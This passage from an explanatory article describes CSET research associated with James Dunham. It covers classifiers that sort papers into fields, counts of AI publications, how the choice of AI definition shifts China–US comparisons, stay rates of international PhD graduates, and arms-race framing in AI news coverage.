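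The English results had problems too. Toney-Wails and Dunham looked at 127,257 papers from the 13 leading AI conferences that CSET later used to compare its methods. The best match was computer science for 57 per cent of the papers, but physics for 27 per cent. Such errors may help explain the method's low recall in that comparison.

*Multi-Label Field Classification for Scientific Documents using Expert and Crowd-sourced Knowledge* (Gelles and Dunham, 2024) extended the hierarchy to about 1,100 fields. Dunham and Rebecca Gelles, a colleague on the data team, consulted subject experts and existing classifications to add more than 800 narrow fields within nine areas, including AI, computer security, semiconductors and genetics. Scoring 207 million publications on every field produced 230 billion scores.

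The narrow fields cover only nine areas, so a theology paper fits none of them but still has a highest-scoring one. Gelles and Dunham therefore accepted a narrow field only if the fields above it also scored well. A paper can count as cryptography, for example, only if computer science is among its top two disciplines and computer security is among its top three fields at the next level.

They tested the results on papers from 55 specialised conferences and journals. The expected field was among a paper's top five in 56.4 per cent of cases, or 81.1 per cent if closely related fields also counted, such as "fairness" for "algorithmic bias". They also checked 56 papers from distant subjects, such as art history and chemistry, that had been assigned one of the narrow fields, and judged the assignment correct for 38 of them. On computational linguistics papers that other researchers had labelled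 by hand, precision and recall were both .60.

These scores are much lower than the AI classifier's, but the task is harder, with hundreds of possible answers instead of two. ETO considers the method reliable in aggregate but warns that results for individual papers can be questionable. The method also relies on Wikipedia, and Gelles and Dunham point out that the newest fields may not yet have an article there.

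### Datasets, tools and the AI Index

CSET's licences do not allow it to publish the corpus, but since April 2024 it has published the topic labels in an open dataset for use with OpenAlex. ETO updates the dataset every month. For each work in OpenAlex, it records whether CSET's models classified the work as relevant to AI, computer vision, language processing, robotics, cybersecurity, AI safety, LLMs or chips. The entry is blank if a model did not run on a work, usually because there was no English text, so treating blanks as "no" will undercount research in other languages.

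ETO also used the labels to build several free online tools. The Research Almanac shows trends, leading countries and leading organisations for each topic. The Country Activity Tracker compares countries' AI research, and the Private-sector AI-Related Activity Tracker (PARAT) does the same for companies.

The Map of Science groups publications into nearly 92,000 clusters by their citations and the similarity of their text. When users filter it by a topic such as AI safety, they see every cluster in which at least 10 per cent of the papers from the past five years are labelled with that topic, so up to 90 per cent of those papers may be about something else. Users can set a different threshold.

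CSET's counts reached a wider audience through the AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* used CSET data on publications and patents. It reported about 242,000 AI publications in English and Chinese for 2022, up from 88,000 in 2010. Stanford HAI noted that these figures differed slightly from those in the previous edition because CSET had changed its methods and sources.

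A year later, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) replaced CSET's publication data with its own analysis of OpenAlex. It used the CSO Classifier, a program that matches papers to a list of 15,000 computer science topics. The report counted 242,740 AI publications in 2023, up 19.7 per cent from the year before. That implies about 203,000 for 2022, about a sixth below CSET's number for that year. The new count excludes papers in Chinese. Stanford HAI acknowledges that it may also miss AI research outside computer science, because the classifier was run only on papers that OpenAlex places in that field.

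Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses the same database and classifier, and counts about 258,000 AI publications for 2024.

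## What the policy reports measured and found

The AI Index's totals changed when Stanford HAI changed its database and classifier. In *AI Definitions Affect Policymaking* (2020), Murdick, Dunham and Melot had already found that a more sensitive result, the year in which China overtook the United States in AI research, depended on how analysts defined AI and which data they used.

### Definitions and the race between China and the United States

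Murdick and colleagues gave several reasons why AI is hard to define. The concept changes with the technology, experts disagree about what lies at its edges, and its many sub-areas use different methods for different tasks. Even people who agree on a definition in plain language may not agree on whether a particular paper meets it. They proposed three principles for a definition that analysts can apply:

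- It should capture the judgements of a large group of skilled practitioners, continuously or at regular intervals.
- It should consist of sub-areas that have active communities of researchers and practitioners.
- It should link AI and each sub-area to specific examples of relevant articles and, eventually, patents and products.

The arXiv classifier is trained on the subject tags that authors give their own papers. This largely fits these principles, though Murdick and colleagues acknowledged that people could disagree about which experts to learn from.

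They compared the classifier with CSET's keyword list and the Elsevier method on English-language articles published since 2010. The classifier flagged 1.73 million articles, the Elsevier method 1.42 million and the keywords 1.08 million. All three flagged only 504,000 of the same articles, or 18.8 per cent of those flagged by at least one. That share rose to 32 per cent among the most-cited one per cent of articles. The OECD's AI Policy Observatory, a public data site launched that year, used another definition, and only 32 per cent of its 2.69 million articles overlapped with CSET's.

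Murdick and colleagues compared countries using the most-cited one per cent of each year's AI articles. They credited an article to China, the United States or the European Union if it had at least one author at an institution there and none in the other two. They then looked for the year when China's share passed each of the others.

| Research area | China passed the EU | China passed the US |
|---|---|---|
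| All AI | 2015 | 2018 |
| Computer vision | 2014 | 2017 |
| Robotics | 2017 | 2019 |
| Natural language processing | 2019 | Not by 2019 |

The first row alone does not show the American lead in language research, but the differences between the rows are small. When Murdick and colleagues repeated the analysis on each of their three databases separately, the crossing years differed by one to three years. The order in which China overtook the United States in vision, robotics and AI as a whole may therefore be less certain than it appears in the table.

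Carissa Schoenick of the Allen Institute for AI had used a similar measure in 2019 and projected that China would not pass the United States until 2025. Murdick and colleagues suggested possible reasons for the seven-year difference. The institute had counted papers that Microsoft Academic Graph labelled "artificial intelligence", a set that overlapped with CSET's by only 29 per cent. It had also inferred countries from the names and websites of institutions and the language of the articles, while CSET looked up each institution's location. The two methods assigned different countries to 10 per cent of the articles.

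The remaining reason concerns citations. The institute used citation counts from one database, whereas CSET took the highest count from three. Many articles also have the same number of citations, so the cutoff for the top one per cent can fall among tied articles. Suppose the top one per cent should contain ten articles, but seven have more than 20 citations and eight have exactly 20. CSET would include all 15. An analyst who stops at ten has to choose three of the eight arbitrarily, which can change a country's share. Murdick and colleagues did not calculate how much each difference contributed to the gap.

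They called citation shares a "simple, imperfect approximation" of national competition. Citations reflect an article's influence on other researchers, and people cite work for many reasons. Citation counts don't show whether a country can turn research into products or military systems, and these counts left out everything published in other languages. The one per cent cut-off was somewhat arbitrary, and a less selective one generally gave China a larger share. The shares also don't reflect nationality, since a Chinese scientist at an American university counts towards the American total.

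Murdick and colleagues recommended that policy advisers and agencies check how their choice of definition affects their conclusions and share the underlying data openly. They also advised combining databases and illustrating any plain-language definition with examples of what is and isn't AI.

### Where AI graduates go

Many of the researchers behind America's share came from abroad, so CSET also studied whether they stay. For *Keeping Top AI Talent in the United States* (December 2019), Remco Zwetsloot, Dunham, Arnold and Tina Huang collected career data on 2,000 recent AI PhD graduates of American universities and analysed 43,000 immigration records of AI professionals.

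About 90 per cent of the international graduates took a job in the United States, and more than 80 per cent stayed for at least five years. The five-year rate exceeded 90 per cent for students from China, India, Iran and Taiwan, and was around 75 per cent for Europeans. Fewer than a fifth of those who left went to China. The team found no sign that retention had fallen, despite a widespread belief that it had. *Foreign Policy* later cited the report's figure for Chinese AI graduates, which CSET gave as 91 per cent after five years.

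In the report, Zwetsloot and colleagues recommended that Congress write Optional Practical Training (OPT) into law. This programme lets international graduates work for a limited time on their student visas. The researchers also suggested a visa for entrepreneurs and an end to numerical limits on permanent residency for graduates in demand. The career data show how many people stayed under the existing rules, but not how many more would stay under these reforms.

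Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot (2020) then surveyed graduates about their reasons in *Career Preferences of AI Talent*. They searched dissertations from 20 leading AI programmes for any of 100 AI-related keywords and removed false matches by hand. They found email addresses for 2,325 of the authors, of whom 254 (11 per cent) completed the survey between November 2019 and January 2020.

Three-quarters of respondents would consider working in academia and 68 per cent at a large company, but only 31 per cent in government. They rated government jobs lowest for growth opportunities, colleagues and freedom to pursue their own research, which were among the things they cared about most. Fewer than one in five said anyone had ever approached them about a government job. Aiken and colleagues could not tell whether more recruitment would change their minds.

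The survey probably overstates the preference for academia. Of the respondents, 54 per cent worked in academia and 38 per cent in the private sector. Among a similar group of graduates whose CVs CSET coded for the 2019 report, the figures were 34 and 60 per cent. Academics may be more willing to answer surveys, and universities often publish their email addresses.

The same three authors reported the answers about immigration in *Immigration Pathways and Plans of AI Talent* (2020). Of the 69 non-citizens working in the United States, 60 per cent had experienced significant difficulties with its immigration system, and most of those said the difficulties made them more likely to leave. Only 12 per cent of non-citizens working in other countries reported such difficulties there, but that is about three people in a group of 24.

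Only 43 respondents had left the United States. Of these, 60 per cent called job opportunities abroad extremely relevant to their decision, 57 per cent said the same of family obligations, and 33 per cent, or about 14 people, said the same of the immigration system. Chinese graduates were also somewhat underrepresented, partly because CSET had more trouble finding valid email addresses for people working in China. Aiken and colleagues concluded that immigration reform might keep some graduates who would otherwise leave, but would make little difference to those who left only for family or a particular job.

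### Intending to stay and staying

Larger government surveys cover all of science and engineering but don't single out AI. The National Science Foundation (NSF) asks everyone who completes a PhD at an American university where they intend to live in the following year, and about 92 per cent answer. *Trends in U.S. Intention-to-Stay Rates of International Ph.D. Graduates* (Zwetsloot, Feldgoise and Dunham, 2020) used the answers from 2000 to 2017. In 2017, 87 per cent of international graduates in computer science planned to stay, compared with 69 per cent in agriculture. Across all the fields in the report, the rate among Chinese graduates fell from 95 per cent in 2000–2005 to 87 per cent in 2012–2017, with most of the decline before 2010.

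People can change their plans, so Corrigan, Dunham and Zwetsloot (2022), in *The Long-Term Stay Rates of International STEM PhD Graduates*, used another NSF survey, which follows graduates through their careers and went to a sample of 124,580 PhD holders in 2017. They estimated that 77 per cent of the 178,000 international graduates from 2000 to 2015 still lived in the United States in February 2017. They had first used the 2019 survey, which gave almost the same overall rate. They set it aside after the NSF warned that people living abroad had been less likely to respond, which could bias the results for individual countries.

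The two reports together give a rough measure of the gap between intending to stay and staying. Weighting each country's intention rate by its number of graduates, about 80 per cent of those who finished in 2000–2005 intended to stay, and about 74 per cent lived in the United States in 2017. For graduates of 2006–2011, the figures are about 82 and 76 per cent.

The gap is much smaller for the two largest nationalities. Of the Chinese graduates from 2000–2005, 95 per cent intended to stay and 94 per cent were there in 2017. For Indians, the rates were 93 and 89 per cent. Among everyone else, about 70 per cent intended to stay but only 60 per cent were there. Not everyone who left had changed their mind, since the survey asked only about plans for the first year after graduation.

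Corrigan and colleagues concluded that fears of a "reverse brain drain" to China were largely unfounded for PhD graduates in these fields. Their data support this conclusion about how many graduates left, but don't show what the roughly 5,000 Chinese graduates who left went on to do, which is the main concern of people who worry about technology transfer.

The newest official figures come from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), the NSF's statistical office. Its *U.S. stay rates for S&E doctorates holding temporary U.S. visas* (2026) reports that 73 per cent of graduates from 2017–2019 lived in the United States in February 2023, about five years after their degrees, as did 68 per cent of graduates from 2012–2014, after about ten years. In 2021, the five- and ten-year rates were 71 and 65 per cent, according to NCSES's *Temporary visa holders receiving S&E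 doctorates in 2015–17 and 2010–12* (2024). NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients with temporary visas intending to stay* reports that 75.8 per cent of temporary visa holders who completed a PhD in any field in 2024 planned to stay, up from 72 per cent in 2018.

| Graduates | Measure | All | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2017, Zwetsloot and colleagues | Intended to stay | about 82% | 87% | 91% |
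| 2000–2015, Corrigan and colleagues | In the US in 2017 | 77% | 90% | 87% |
| 2012–2014, NCSES | In the US in 2023 | 68% | 85% | 75% |
| 2017–2019, NCSES | In the US in 2023 | 73% | 83% | 86% |
| 2024, all fields, NCSES | Intended to stay | 76% | 79% | 88% |

The NCSES stay rates are lower than CSET's partly because they include social scientists, about half of whom leave. Without social scientists, the rates would be about 77 per cent after five years and 71 per cent after ten. In Corrigan and colleagues' data for 2017, the rates for graduates at similar stages were about 78 and 76 per cent. The five-year rate therefore hardly changed, while the ten-year rate seems to have fallen.

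Indian graduates may account for part of that fall. In 2017, 86 per cent of Indians who had graduated in 2012–2013 were still in the United States, as were 94 per cent of those who had graduated in 2014–2015. By 2023, the rate for roughly the same group, the graduates of 2012–2014, was 75 per cent. Chinese graduates had the same rates as Indians in 2017, but their 2023 rate was 85 per cent. Corrigan and colleagues had warned that more Indians might leave because of the limit on how many green cards, or permanent residence permits, can go to people from one country. In April 2021, more than 380,000 Indians were waiting for employment-based green cards. The drop fits this warning, but the two surveys' groups don't match exactly and the NCSES figures don't include reasons for leaving.

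All these stay rates predate the tighter visa rules and higher fees for H-1B visas, the main temporary permit for skilled workers. ITIF's *China Welcomes STEM Talent While the United States Pushes It Away* (2025) describes these changes. The rates also leave out people with lower degrees. In 2020, Zwetsloot and colleagues knew of no data for studying master's graduates systematically. O'Brien (2024) has since estimated that half of international master's graduates stay long-term, compared with three-quarters of PhD graduates and fewer than a fifth of bachelor's graduates.

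### The language of an arms race

CSET also measured how often journalists and officials describe AI as a contest. For *Mainframes*, its analysts searched more than 4,000 English-language articles published between 2012 and 2019 by Reuters, *Defense One* and *Foreign Affairs*. They looked for a "competition frame", which covered phrases such as "arms race", "Sputnik moment" and "battle for talent". They also recorded whether the writer used the frame to explain events, to call for change or to criticise the idea of a race. The number of articles with the frame grew, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015.

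The sequel, *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles, Dunham and Aiken, 2021), searched 7.9 million articles from 325 news sources. It compared the competition frame with three others: killer robots, a world without work, and an economic gold rush. Competition was the most common, with 1,702 occurrences, while none of the others reached 700. But only 2.6 per cent of the 125,567 articles that mentioned AI used any of the four frames.

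The search looked for set phrases, some of which had to appear within 20 characters of a mention of AI, so it would have missed writers who described a race in other words. It also counted competition between companies. About 30 per cent of the occurrences of the competition frame came from the press release services PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, so a good part of this language probably came from corporate publicity rather than journalists.

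Imbrie and colleagues suggested that a hardening of views in specialist foreign policy outlets before 2015 might have encouraged the general press to see AI as a competition. They didn't test this. They recommended that policymakers monitor such narratives, because a focus on rivalry could make it harder to cooperate on standards and safety.

Dunham also worked on studies of AI research in Russia and China. *Russian AI Research 2010–2018*, which CSET published in October 2020, examines a period when the Russian government increased university funding and introduced reforms to make the country a leader in AI. As part of that effort, Russian researchers published more in English, so growth in their English-language output can partly reflect a change of language rather than more research. Officials in both countries like to publicise their partnership on AI, and in *Headline or Trend Line?*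 (August 2021), Dunham and colleagues assessed how much the two actually cooperate.

### Surveillance, biotechnology and open science

Other projects applied the same kind of counting to particular uses of AI. A 2022 data brief on visual surveillance used bibliometrics to track research that could help governments or companies watch people, and to estimate its share of overall research. The topic is hard to delimit because the same technique may recognise a face in a crowd or unlock a phone. Publication counts also can't show which systems anyone has deployed.

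Steph Batalis, Aiken and Dunham studied how biotechnology researchers use AI, based on papers from the Merged Academic Corpus. CSET presents the study as a response to opposing narratives about AI in biotechnology.

CSET's profile of Dunham also links to a comment that the centre sent the Department of Commerce in 2024 in response to a request for information, and to a report on a March 2025 workshop where more than 30 experts discussed open science and metascience, the study of how research works. The profile does not show whether he helped write either document.
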